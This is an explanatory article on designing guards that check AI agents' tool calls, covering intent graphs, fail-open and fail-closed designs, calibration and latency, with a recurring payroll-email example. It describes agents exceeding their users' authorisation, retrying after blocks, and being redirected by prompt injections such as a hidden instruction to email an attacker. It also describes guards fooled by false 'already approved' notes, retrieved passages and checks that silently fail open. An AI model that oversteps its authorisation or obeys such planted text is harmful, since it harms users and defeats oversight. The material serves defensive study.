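The three products' checkers approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. On one set of 84 actions, Codex's usual checking model missed 77 and a stronger one missed 82.

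To separate the causes, the researchers had nine models judge 143 out-of-scope actions and 84 authorised ones by the same procedure. They then added to each request a sentence stating its limits, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to one named project. The share of out-of-scope actions that the models missed fell from 58% to 9%, and the share of authorised actions that they wrongly blocked fell from 25% to 9%.

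Facts about the targets helped only when combined with these statements of limits. When the models were given the results of earlier tool calls and each target's current owner and status, but no statement of limits, they still missed 59%. With both, they missed 1%. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so the checker can't apply a rule about ownership until it finds out whose job it is. Tenant-policy checkers also need both rules and facts.

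The researchers wrote the added statements from the same answer key that decided which actions were out of scope, so the statements were complete. The 9% therefore measures how well the models apply limits when none are missing. The study did not test incomplete or mistaken statements, though a real user might mention the project and forget to mention ownership.

The answer key also affects how to read the original 58%. In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results. The checkers had no access to these rules, so their misses mostly reflect missing information, not poor judgment.

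Stating the limits explicitly helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. With the original requests, 91 of 384 runs ended with an out-of-scope change. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

A checker can also classify an action as unauthorised and still approve it. Codex's checker rates how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 76 out-of-scope actions low on authorisation. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

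### Turning a request into a plan

The checks described so far call a language model for every action. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a method that calls one at the start of a task and uses ordinary code for most of what follows. The method is designed to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

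1. **Write the plan.** Before the agent reads anything, a language model receives the user's request and the list of available tools. It produces an intent graph, which lists the steps the task should need and the tools allowed for each.
2. **Limit the arguments.** Where the request fixes a value, such as a recipient's name, the plan includes a small test for it. Values that the agent has to look up stay open.
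3. **Set the order.** An arrow from one step to another means that the first must come before the second.
4. **Check each call.** A program tests whether the tool is in the plan, whether the earlier steps are complete and whether the arguments pass. It blocks a call that uses the wrong tool or comes too early, and flags one with the wrong arguments.
5. **Let harmless lookups through.** Tools that only read the user's own data can skip the checks. Fetching a web page can't, because an attacker could smuggle data out in the address.
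6. **Escalate doubtful calls.** A reasoning model reviews whatever the program has blocked or flagged. It sees the request, the plan and the agent's earlier calls, but not what the tools returned, so planted text in a document can't reach it directly. It also has a checking tool of its own, which can test, for example, whether a recipient's name appears in the request. If the review fails, the call stays flagged.

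In Shavit's example, a user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people coming to a networking event. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a hidden instruction to email an attacker, and the agent tries to send the email. The program blocks the call because sending email is not in the plan.

Shavit replayed recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on 76 AgentDojo tasks, with and without attacks. In the table, an attack counts as successful if its first harmful step gets past the checks. The last two columns show how often the method interfered with ordinary tasks.

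| Checks | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks with a blocked or flagged call | Ordinary tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, with lookups exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

Most of the protection comes from the list of tools. Checking the order stopped a few more attacks but nearly doubled the share of ordinary tasks with a blocked call, because agents often take legitimate steps in an unexpected order. Exempting lookups reduced false blocks without letting more attacks succeed.

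Shavit tested the reviewing model on one of the three sets of plans, adding it to the version in the last row. The model approved seven of the 28 ordinary calls that the program had stopped and none of the 226 harmful ones. The share of ordinary tasks with a blocked or flagged call fell from 27.6% to 21.1%.

Writing a plan took a median of 3.6 seconds per task, and each review took about as long. The program took less than six microseconds per call, so the time the method takes hardly grows with the length of a task unless many calls need a review.

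These results have two serious limits. Replaying old runs can't show whether an agent would have found another way to carry out the attack or finish an ordinary task. The recorded agent was also unusually easy to deceive. In a small live trial with GPT-5.2, the agent ignored the planted instruction in all 20 runs even without a guard, so the method had nothing to prevent.

AgentDojo includes a simpler defence that worked almost as well, a filter that has a language model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts. In live runs, it cut the attack success rate to 6.5% without reducing the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

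For the payroll request, the plan would be to read the new starters' records and email the accountant. The email with the account numbers would pass because it uses the right tool, comes at the right point and goes to the right person. A plan could include a test on the body of the email, but 61% of the steps in Shavit's plans had no limits on arguments.

### Asking about actions nobody requested

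MAS-Guard's expert on actions (Kachuee and colleagues, October 2026) receives the conversation so far, the proposed tool calls and the tool definitions. It checks for a clear mismatch with the user's task, an action the user didn't request or one the user had rejected. If it finds one, the system pauses and asks the user to confirm. It allows doubtful calls, whereas Shavit's reviewing model tends to leave them flagged.

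The expert skips a tool only if the tool's definition marks it as read-only. It checks all other tools, which is a sensible default because developers often leave definitions incomplete.

The expert assesses only the kind of action. It doesn't receive the current call's arguments, and its instructions are to ignore whether the recipient is authorised and whether the action follows the organisation's rules. It would allow the payroll email because the user asked for an email.

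MAS-Guard's separate check against a written job description fits the payroll case better. One sample description, for an agent that sends notifications, allows the agent to include only the information needed for the requested notification. A rule like that would give the guard a basis for flagging the account numbers at either employer.

Kachuee and colleagues did not test the expert on actions separately from the other two experts. Their experiments had no users to ask for confirmation, so actions that needed it didn't run. The results therefore don't show how often the expert would interrupt users or how carefully users would answer.

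### Why intent cannot grant permission

All of these tools depend on what the user says, which may be false. In a test from *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an unauthorised user asked an AI hiring assistant to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate. The assistant obeyed 65% of the time when it had no information about where the request came from. Rules about which roles could change the hiring criteria reduced this to 6%. A language model still applied those rules, which may be why some requests got through.

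An action check does not protect against a different person taking over a session, because it judges the agent's actions against the request. Shavit tested this by replacing the user mid-session. The new user's requests produced new plans, the agent's actions matched them, and the check detected the change no better than chance.

The solution is to let a request narrow what an agent may do but never widen it. Write T for the set of actions that the tenant's rules allow this user, and U for the set that the request covers. The guard should allow an action a only if

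a ∈ T ∩ U.

A false or careless request can add anything to U, but T ∩ U still contains only what is in T. If a user at employer B writes "include the account numbers, I have permission", the account numbers enter U, but the email is still forbidden because they are not in T. The guard also should not treat the user's claim as evidence of an attack, which would repeat the mistake that Campbell and colleagues found.

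This works less well when a rule depends on purpose. If employer A allowed account numbers to leave the company only for paying staff, T would depend on why the user wanted to send them, and a dishonest user could falsely claim that reason. The guard would then need other evidence, such as a payroll run due this week.

Despite these limitations, intent is useful evidence. It can show that a permitted action is not what the user wanted, which no policy lookup can do. It can also show that a request is too vague to judge. If the user had written "send the accountant whatever she needs", an accurate classifier would return "unclear", and the guard could ask the user to clarify. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the limits are uncertain, but did not measure how many questions this would take.

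### The payroll email

The user asked the assistant to send a summary of new starters to the accountant. The email contains the five names, start dates and full account numbers. To be useful here, the classifier has to compare each part of the email with the request, since a single label for the whole email would hide the problem. With invented confidences, it could return:

| What it checked | Result | Confidence | Reason |
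|---|---|---|---|
| Type of request | Payroll report | 0.98 | The user wants a summary of new starters |
| Harmful purpose | No sign | 0.95 | The request is routine |
| Emailing the accountant | Serves the request | 0.99 | The user named this recipient |
| Names and start dates | Serve the request | 0.96 | A summary of new starters normally includes them |
| Five full account numbers | Not requested | 0.84 | The user did not mention payments or bank details |

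The last confidence is lower because some users would expect a payroll summary to include bank details. The intent classifier returns the same results at both employers. At B, these results are consistent with the policy checker's, which call for removing the account numbers. At A, the policy checker allows the same five numbers that the intent classifier labels as not requested.

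## Turning tool results into a verdict

The guard can turn its tools' results into one verdict by applying fixed rules about which result takes precedence, combining the results into a score, or having a language model reason about them.

### Fixed rules

One common fixed rule is an ordered list in which the first match decides. *Route Before Response* (2026) uses one for customer-service software. Its rules cover safety problems, unsupported requests, unverified identity and missing permission, among others, and a last rule with no condition allows everything else. The order matters when a request matches rules with different outcomes. For example, a request that is both dangerous and unclear goes to a person if the safety rule comes before the rule for unclear requests. Otherwise, it only gets a clarifying question.

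Another kind of rule lets extra findings make a verdict stricter but never more lenient. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, tested this with a small model that gives a message several labels in one pass. One label is "safe" or "unsafe", and the others name categories of harm and jailbreak strategies, which are ways of talking a model out of its rules. Any harm or jailbreak label turns "safe" into "unsafe", and none can do the reverse. These are the F1 scores on five sets of prompts:

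| Labels that can mark a prompt unsafe | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety label only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Safety and harm | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Safety and jailbreak | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| All three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

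The harm labels raised the average by 0.7 points, but adding the jailbreak labels removed more than half of that gain. The gains came from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, where most prompts are clearly harmful and a stricter guard is very unlikely to score lower. On OpenAI Moderation, which has more borderline prompts, using all the labels lowered the score by 6.1 points. Most real traffic is harmless, so the average probably overstates how well the stricter rules would work in use.

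GLiGuard also has a rule that works in the other direction, counting an answer as safe if the model detects a refusal, whatever the other labels are. This rule would wrongly mark as safe an answer such as "I can't email the account numbers, but here they are".

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a guard blocks whenever any of three tools fires, and each tool falsely flags 2% of permitted cases. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. If the tools' errors are independent, the share of permitted cases that the guard blocks is

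1 − 0.98³ = 5.88%.

Now suppose that 1% of 10,000 cases are violations and that the tools together catch 95% of them. The guard could also run a second check on everything it is about to block. Say this check clears 80% of the false alarms but also wrongly clears 5% of the real violations:

| Design | Correct blocks | False blocks | Misses | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
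| Block if any tool fires | 95 | about 582 | 5 | 14% |
| The same, with a second check | about 90 | about 116 | about 10 | 44% |

Without the second check, about six of every seven blocks are mistakes, even though each tool classifies about 98% of permitted cases correctly. The second check removes most of these mistakes but doubles the number of missed violations.

Errors are independent if one tool's error on a message doesn't change the chance that another tool errs on it. Real tools often make errors on the same messages. Without the independence assumption, the combined rate lies between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates (*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, 2026). Here that is 2% to 6%, or 198 to 594 false blocks, so the figure that assumes independence is close to the worst case.

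Assuming that tools err independently is optimistic when estimating misses. If two tools check for the same violation and each misses 10% of cases, independent errors would let 1% past both. If both tools miss the same cases, 10% get through, which is within Ray's bounds. Two detectors trained on similar data may therefore catch far fewer violations together than their separate scores suggest.

An operator who wants to keep the combined false-alarm rate at 2% has to hold each of the three tools to about 0.67%, which makes each tool miss more cases. A third tool may not be worth the extra misses. In the tests from *Online Shift Detection*, the best single classifier detected 46 of 49 cases, the best pair detected 48, and adding a third classifier did not increase that number.

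### Combining results into a score

A rule based only on whether a tool fired treats a confidence of 0.81 the same as one of 0.99, while a score can reflect the difference. If the score is calibrated, 30% of the cases scored 0.3, for example, are violations.

With a calibrated score p, the threshold follows from m and b, the costs of a miss and a false block. Blocking is cheaper when pm > (1 − p)b, which means when

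p > b / (m + b).

If a miss does ten times as much damage as a false block, the guard should block anything with more than a 1/11 (about 9%) chance of being a violation. *VX-One* (2026), a paper on detecting network attacks, points out that using the default threshold of 0.5 means treating a missed attack and a false alarm as equally harmful.

Calibrating each tool does not make their combined score calibrated. Suppose one tool gives a 0.5 probability that an email contains an account number, another gives a 0.5 probability that the recipient is unapproved, and both are perfectly calibrated. Multiplying these gives a 0.25 probability that the email has both problems. But the true probability could be anywhere from 0, if the problems never occur together, to 0.5, if they always do. The product can therefore be off by as much as 0.25, which is the same worst-case error that *VX-One* finds.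 The operator therefore has to calibrate the final score on labelled cases.

The formula for combining the probabilities should also be fitted to data. *Send Probabilities, Not Answers* (2026) compared ways of pooling object-detection reports from teams of cameras. A fitted formula scored more than four points higher than the best language model given the same probabilities. The result may differ for guards, but there is little reason to expect a language model to be good at this arithmetic.

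A score works better for uncertain evidence than for firm rules. If employer B bans emailing account numbers, evidence that the request is routine should never offset the ban, but in a weighted sum it could.

### A guaranteed limit on misses

Raising a guard's threshold trades false blocks for misses. Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* describes the best possible version of this trade-off, and also a method for choosing a point on it with a guarantee, called conformal calibration:

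1. Collect n known violations and record the guard's risk score for each.
2. Choose δ, the largest acceptable share of violations to miss.
3. Let k be the number of collected violations that score below the threshold. Raise the threshold as far as possible while keeping (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ δ.

The guard will then miss at most a share δ of new violations, averaged over the possible sets of examples. This holds for any scoring model, even a bad one, provided the new violations are exchangeable with the collected ones, as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool.

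The guarantee places no limit on false blocks. With fewer than 19 examples, (k + 1)/(n + 1) is above 5% even when k is zero, so a guard with a 5% limit has to block everything. Ray's test had only 35 attack instructions and used half of them at a time for calibration, so all 23 models blocked everything at the 5% limit. At 10%, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but falsely blocked 78% of permitted instructions.

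Longer tasks need more calibration examples. If an agent takes 20 actions and the operator wants at most a 5% chance of any violation getting through, the simplest method is to set a limit of 0.25% for each action, which takes at least 399 examples. Calibrating on whole tasks instead of single actions avoids dividing the limit by 20, but requires a collection of complete tasks.

### When a blocked agent tries again

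Blocking can break the condition the guarantee depends on, because a blocked agent may next try something that looks nothing like the collected violations.

Ray illustrates this with two imaginary agents that behave identically when no guard is running. After a guard blocks them for the first time, one agent stops safely and the other may propose a new violation. An operator can't tell which agent they have from recordings made without the guard, no matter how many recordings they collect.

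Ray then ran a real agent, built on a model with seven billion parameters, through 949 test tasks with and without a guard:

| Guard | Successful attacks | Share of calls the guard stopped | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | – | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The smaller model was safer mainly because it stopped most of what the agent tried to do. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, the larger model prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 22 succeeded only when it was running. The smaller model prevented 34, and 5 succeeded only when it was running. Some of these changes in outcome may be chance variation between runs, but counting only the prevented attacks would overstate the benefit.

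An operator should test the guard on live runs in which the agent can respond to blocks. Limiting retries also helps. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the coding agent's guard returns the reason for each block with an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it hands control to a person.

### A model that reads the findings

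Claude Code's auto mode has a second check like the one in the false-alarm example, and its performance has been measured. A language model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model evaluates the action again, this time writing out its reasoning.

| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Overeager actions missed, out of 52 | Simulated data theft missed, out of 1,000 |
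|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The overeager actions are real cases in which an agent exceeded what its user had authorised. If 1% of actions were violations like these, reasoning would raise the share of blocks that are correct from about 10% to 68%, but misses would more than double. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 cases.

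In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The payroll guard could make the same mistake by reading "send a summary" as permission to send account numbers.

A model can also answer narrow questions while code does the rest. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which checks an agent's action before it runs. Code tests facts in the records, such as dates and amounts, and a model gives probabilities for yes-or-no questions about the conversation. A logical rule then combines the results. The rule can include alternatives, such as an airline policy that permits a cancellation if any of four conditions holds.

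On 50 airline tasks, an agent running on GPT-4.1 completed 50% without checks, 57% with the model's questions alone, 68% with code alone and 72% with both. The difference between code alone and both is two tasks in a single trial, so most of the measured benefit came from code. Asking the agent to reconsider every change, without checking anything, left its completion rate at 50%. But when the agent ran on a different model, a similar reminder helped as much as the real checks.

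### Findings that a model must not overrule

False evidence can also mislead a model that reasons about evidence. Ray added to the judging models' input a short, false note that an administrator had already approved the action. For eight of the 11 models, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points, although the action had not changed.

Claude Code limits what its model can be talked into. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. The operator's rules then apply in a fixed order, which Anthropic documents as follows:

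1. **Deny and ask rules** run in ordinary code before the model is involved. The model can't override them.
2. **Hard-deny rules** tell the model to block an action whatever the user wants. The default one covers sending data to outsiders.
3. **Soft-deny rules** tell the model to block an action unless an exception applies or the user asked for exactly that action. "Force-push this branch" is specific enough, but "clean up the repo" is not.

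Hard-deny rules are still sentences that a model has to interpret. Anthropic therefore recommends the coded deny rules for anything that must never run.

In the payroll guard, code should handle four findings: the tenant's identity, a failed tenant rule, a recipient missing from the approved list, and a required check that did not run. A model may add a block or a redaction to these results but should never remove one. The model is more useful when the finding is a guess, such as whether an eight-digit number is an account number or an invoice number. Even then, an attacker could label account numbers as invoice numbers, so comparing the numbers with the employee records would be safer.

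### Conflicting and missing results

The results of the policy checker and the intent classifier at employer A don't conflict, because one concerns what A permits and the other what the user wanted. Tools conflict when they give different answers to the same question. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a service that evaluates every rule with two separate programs and returns an error instead of a decision if they disagree on any rule.

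The software that called the service then has to handle the missing decision. A fail-closed design blocks the action, and a fail-open design allows it. Suppose a lookup times out at random on 1% of the 10,000 cases in the earlier example. Those 100 cases contain about 99 permitted actions and one violation, so failing closed is worthwhile only if a missed violation does more than 99 times as much damage as a false block.

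This calculation changes if an attacker can cause the timeout, for instance by attaching a very large file. Most of the violations may then be in requests whose checks failed. The choice should depend on what the action could do and who could make the check fail.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) fails open so that a bug in one of its checks can't block legitimate work. PolicyGuard for coding agents fails closed, because Park and colleagues consider leaked data worse than an interrupted programmer. In Shaw's system, the operator chooses between the two for each agent role. Roles fail open by default, and when one does, the software first records that the action is proceeding without a decision, so an auditor can find it later.

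A robot that always fails closed could hurt somebody by refusing a command to stop. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) blocks ordinary actions when its checks fail, but lets operators approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or calling for help.

Some systems fail open by accident. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined 40 AI agent systems and found code in 30 of them that treated invalid replies or failures as normal results. For example, an optional safety check in Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, uses a model to choose "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code returns "allow". Two later safeguards would block the action if the check reported an error, but no error reaches them.

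The record should also distinguish a rule that passed from one that was never evaluated, which Shaw's software marks "not evaluated". A guard that recorded an unevaluated rule as a pass would fail open without anyone noticing.

### A fail-open guard under pressure

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two guards in a simulated online shop where persistent customers try to persuade an assistant to break its policy. Policy-Guard (unrelated to the two earlier systems with similar names) has a language model read the policy, the conversation and the proposed action. If this check malfunctions, the action runs. Tool-Guard uses checks written in code.

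The averages below cover six assistant models. A failure means the assistant took a forbidden action or did not reach the correct safe outcome. In the paired score, an assistant's credit for refusing an attack is proportional to how many related, permitted requests it completed.

| Guard | Failures under attack | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 54.7% |
| Policy-Guard | 29.9% | 56.8% |
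| Tool-Guard | 30.9% | 63.3% |

The guards reduced failures by similar amounts, 9.4 and 8.4 percentage points, but Tool-Guard raised the paired score by 8.6 points and Policy-Guard by 2.0. Policy-Guard apparently interfered with more permitted requests. Failing open can't explain that, because it only lets actions through. Failing open could explain some of the remaining attacks, but the results don't distinguish broken checks from wrong judgments.

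### Redacting or asking instead of blocking

Redaction is better than blocking when the forbidden part is easy to separate and the rest is still useful. In Ray's analysis, if a redaction does a fraction ℓ of the damage of a false block, replacing blocks with redactions reduces the total damage from false alarms to at most ℓ times its original level. With ℓ = 0.2, replacing the 582 false blocks in the earlier example with redactions would reduce the damage to at most that of about 116 false blocks.

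Redaction works only if the redacted message is permitted. If the PII detector finds only four of five account numbers, the redacted message still violates the policy, so the guard should check it again. If the recipient may not receive any payroll data, redaction doesn't help and the guard has to block the message.

Asking a person makes sense when the evidence is uncertain and the person knows the answer. Let a be the cost of the interruption and h the share of violations that the person catches. If the person approves everything that is permitted, asking costs

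a + p(1 − h)m.

With p = 0.3, b = 1, m = 10 and a = 0.2, blocking has an expected loss of 0.7. Asking someone who is always right has a loss of 0.2, so it is the better choice.

People are often much less reliable than this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among a series of routine approval requests. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the automatic guard blocked 89% of the same commands. With h = 0.136, asking has an expected loss of about 2.8 in the example above, four times that of blocking.

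The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which suggests that many click without reading. The testers also got worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more requests. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they do seem to read some questions.

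A guard should therefore ask rarely and specifically, and it should ask someone with the authority to answer. Sentinel's "clarify" verdict goes to the user, which suits a question about what the user meant. But a user at employer B can't waive B's rule, so asking them for permission to send the account numbers would be pointless.

### The payroll verdicts

These rules, which the guard applies in order, would settle the payroll example:

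1. Block the email if the request is off topic, the tenant is unknown or the PII detector fails.
2. If the email breaks a tenant rule, or the guard can't get a fact that the rule needs, remove the part that the rule covers. Block the email if that is impossible.
3. If the email still contains something the user did not request, ask the user about it.
4. Otherwise, allow the email.

| | Employer A | Employer B |
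|---|---|---|
| Scope label | On topic | On topic |
| PII detector | Five account numbers | Five account numbers |
| Tenant-policy checker | Pass: the accountant is approved for all five employees | Fail: account numbers may not leave by email |
| Intent classifier | The user requested the email but not the account numbers | The user requested the email but not the account numbers |
| Verdict | Ask the user whether to include the account numbers | Redact all five and send the rest |

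At A, the email goes out unchanged if the user says yes, and without the account numbers if the user says no. At B, the guard removes the numbers under rule 2, so there is nothing left to ask about under rule 3.

Now suppose the user had written "send the accountant a summary of new starters, including their bank details". The intent classifier's result changes to "requested", and the other tools' results stay the same. At A, rule 3 no longer applies, so the guard allows the whole email without asking a question. At B, the verdict doesn't change, because rule 2 applies regardless of what the user requested.

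## Delay, unreliable tools and unchecked actions

The payroll email has to wait until the guard has gathered its evidence and reached a verdict. Suppose the guard takes 100 milliseconds (ms) each time it reads a case, the PII detector takes 20 ms, the tenant-policy checker 50 ms and the intent classifier 200 ms. With these invented figures, the total depends on how the operator arranges the steps:

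| Arrangement | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tools one after another, then the guard | 20 + 50 + 200 + 100 | 370 ms |
| Tools at the same time, then the guard | 200 + 100 | 300 ms |
| Guard first, then tools and a second pass only if needed | 100, or 100 + 200 + 100 | 100 or 400 ms |

Running the tools in parallel saves only 70 ms, because the guard still waits for the slowest one. If they ran in parallel, doubling the speed of the PII detector would not reduce the delay further.

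If the third guard needs its tools in 30% of cases, its average is

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 400 = 190 ms.

If a share q of cases needs the tools, the average delay is 100 + 300q ms, which is under 300 ms as long as q is below two thirds. But three emails in ten now take 400 ms, longer than running everything in sequence. If an assistant takes ten actions per task and each has an independent 30% chance of needing the tools, 97% of tasks include at least one slow check.

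The first pass also has to identify which cases need tools. A guard that skipped the tools whenever an email looked routine would skip them for the payroll email at employer B. Calling them for every email that leaves the company would be safer.

The guard in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) settles most decisions with ordinary code and sends the remaining 3.1% to a language model, which takes 1.2 seconds per call. The average delay is 0.073 seconds per task, compared with 2.4 seconds if the model judged every action. A task that needs the model still waits at least 1.2 seconds, about 16 times the average. The checker in *StateMirror* (2026), which looks for mistaken tool calls by coding agents, has a median time of 1.5 ms, but one check in 20 takes about 307 ms or more. An operator who sets a time limit should therefore look at the slow cases as well as the average.

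### How long real guards take

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, timed six guards on simulated household robots and tested how well the guards stopped disguised instructions to do something dangerous, such as starting a fire. Without a guard, 47.7% of these attacks ended in harm.

| Guard | How it decides | Guard's time per task | Attacks it never interrupted | Attacks that ended in harm |
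|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Written rules | 0.00 s | 80.5% | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | One model call per check | 0.12–0.60 s | 33–66% | 20–34% |
| RoboGuard | Rules that a language model adapts to each scene | 7.59 s | 82.1% | 23.9% |
| MADRA | A debate among several model agents | 9.72 s | 22.1% | 13.4% |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every action | 22.81 s | 7.2% | 5.8% |

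The times cover only how long the guard itself ran on safe tasks. Guards that used only rules took almost no time, and those that made one model call per check took less than a second. The slow designs all used language models more heavily. RoboSafe stopped the most attacks, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 65% to 11%.

False blocks can also make a guard look fast. With one version of EMBGuard, the robot spent 96% as long on the safe tasks as it did without a guard, because a blocked task ends early. Operators should therefore time the guard separately from the agent.

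An office assistant's delays would differ from a robot's, but tests on software agents also show that language-model calls are slow:

- The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) takes 0.6 seconds per call and 2.5 seconds per task, about 7% of the total task time.
- The guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* takes 1.57 seconds per step, while the agent it protects takes 3.75 seconds. Llama Guard 3 takes 0.15 seconds but gives no reason for its verdict.
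- The guard in *AgentBouncer* (2026) consults a language model about eight times per programming task, which lengthens the average task from 60 to 108 seconds.

The 200 ms in the payroll example is therefore realistic for a small intent classifier. Jev-Guard completes a whole policy review in about 240 ms, but a large model that writes out its reasoning would take much longer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found in *From Shield to Target* that hostile input can slow a reasoning guard considerably.

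An operator can hide some of the delay by running the guard alongside the agent. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs checks on the user's input this way by default, but the agent may already have used its tools by the time a check fails. OpenAI advises making the agent wait when starting it would be too costly or risky. In the payroll case, the guard could check the request while the assistant drafts the summary, if the assistant is allowed to read those records anyway. The email would have to wait for the verdict.

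### When extra text changes the verdict

Extra context can make a guard more permissive, as it did for one of the judges in *ScopeJudge*. When Wang and colleagues gave EMBGuard the robot's camera image along with the user's instruction, the share of attacks it never interrupted rose from 33% to 64%. They suggest that ordinary household scenes made dangerous instructions look safer.

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, found a similar effect with text. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to a language model's input. The experiment worked like this:

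1. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven benchmarks.
2. For each request, they searched English Wikipedia and added the five best-matching passages, each at least 1,000 characters long.
3. They asked a guard to judge the request with and without the passages.
4. They counted a "flip" whenever the two verdicts differed.

They also tested guards on chatbots' answers, keeping each answer the same and adding the passages only to the request shown with it. The five guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, plus OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which they prompted to act as guards.

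On average, 10.9% of verdicts on requests and 8.4% of verdicts on answers flipped. About 72% of the flips on requests went from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on requests. It flipped 24% of its verdicts, nine in ten of them from right to wrong. The passages therefore raised the share of harmful requests it missed by about 19 percentage points.

On 1,569 safe requests, about 14% of verdicts flipped, but two thirds of those flips corrected a mistake. The passages seem to have pushed the guards towards "safe", whether or not that was right. A single passage was enough to cause many of the flips, and even passages chosen at random changed some verdicts.

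Simple remedies did little. More reasoning lowered gpt-oss-120b's flip rate by only 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers. The smaller gpt-oss model reached its output limit before giving a verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced flips in most tests, but on requests it raised the proportion that went from right to wrong for four of the five guards.

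These results mean that an operator can't test a guard on bare messages and assume it will perform equally well once tool results are attached. They don't measure how often the payroll guard's tools would mislead it, because She and colleagues chose passages that should have made no difference to the verdict. A tool result such as "recipient: not approved" is supposed to change the verdict, and it is far shorter than five Wikipedia passages.

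Short results can mislead a model too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, they added a few lines presenting the text as a revision with an earlier score, which they had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in those runs. In a separate classification test, an incorrect earlier label led models to change 10.2% of the judgments they had got right. A warning to disregard the earlier score didn't reduce the shift in scores, but a warning did improve accuracy somewhat in the classification test.

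### Wrong results and missing results

A guard that trusts its tools will also repeat their mistakes. Yang, Song and colleagues tested this on ordinary agents in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), which comes from a different team from the Yang papers discussed earlier. They altered what three tools returned to 14 models, replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one:

| Tool | Wrong results that reached the final answer | The same, where the model was right without the tool |
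|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another language model that summarises documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| A program that does arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The agents sometimes questioned a result in their reasoning, and even stated the correct answer, but still gave the user the wrong one. In a smaller search test, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted about half of the wrong results. Telling agents to verify results helped with all three tools, with little loss of accuracy when the tools were right.

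The most dangerous tool error for a guard is a false all-clear. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment by Liu and Gao in which models checking code for flaws found fewer after an automated scanner had wrongly reported the code clean. It also cites a test in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, so the effect varies with the task. Letting a judge investigate for itself does not fully solve the problem. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges able to run code, read files and query a database could still be swayed by a cue in their input.

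Withholding evidence would usually be worse, though. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), judges that saw only a medical agent's final answer could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, yet they flagged 56% of correct cases. They were much better at telling faulty cases from correct ones when they also saw the agent's tool calls and the patient records it had received. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve their performance overall. A guard should therefore get the records relevant to the case, but it usually doesn't need the agent's reasoning.

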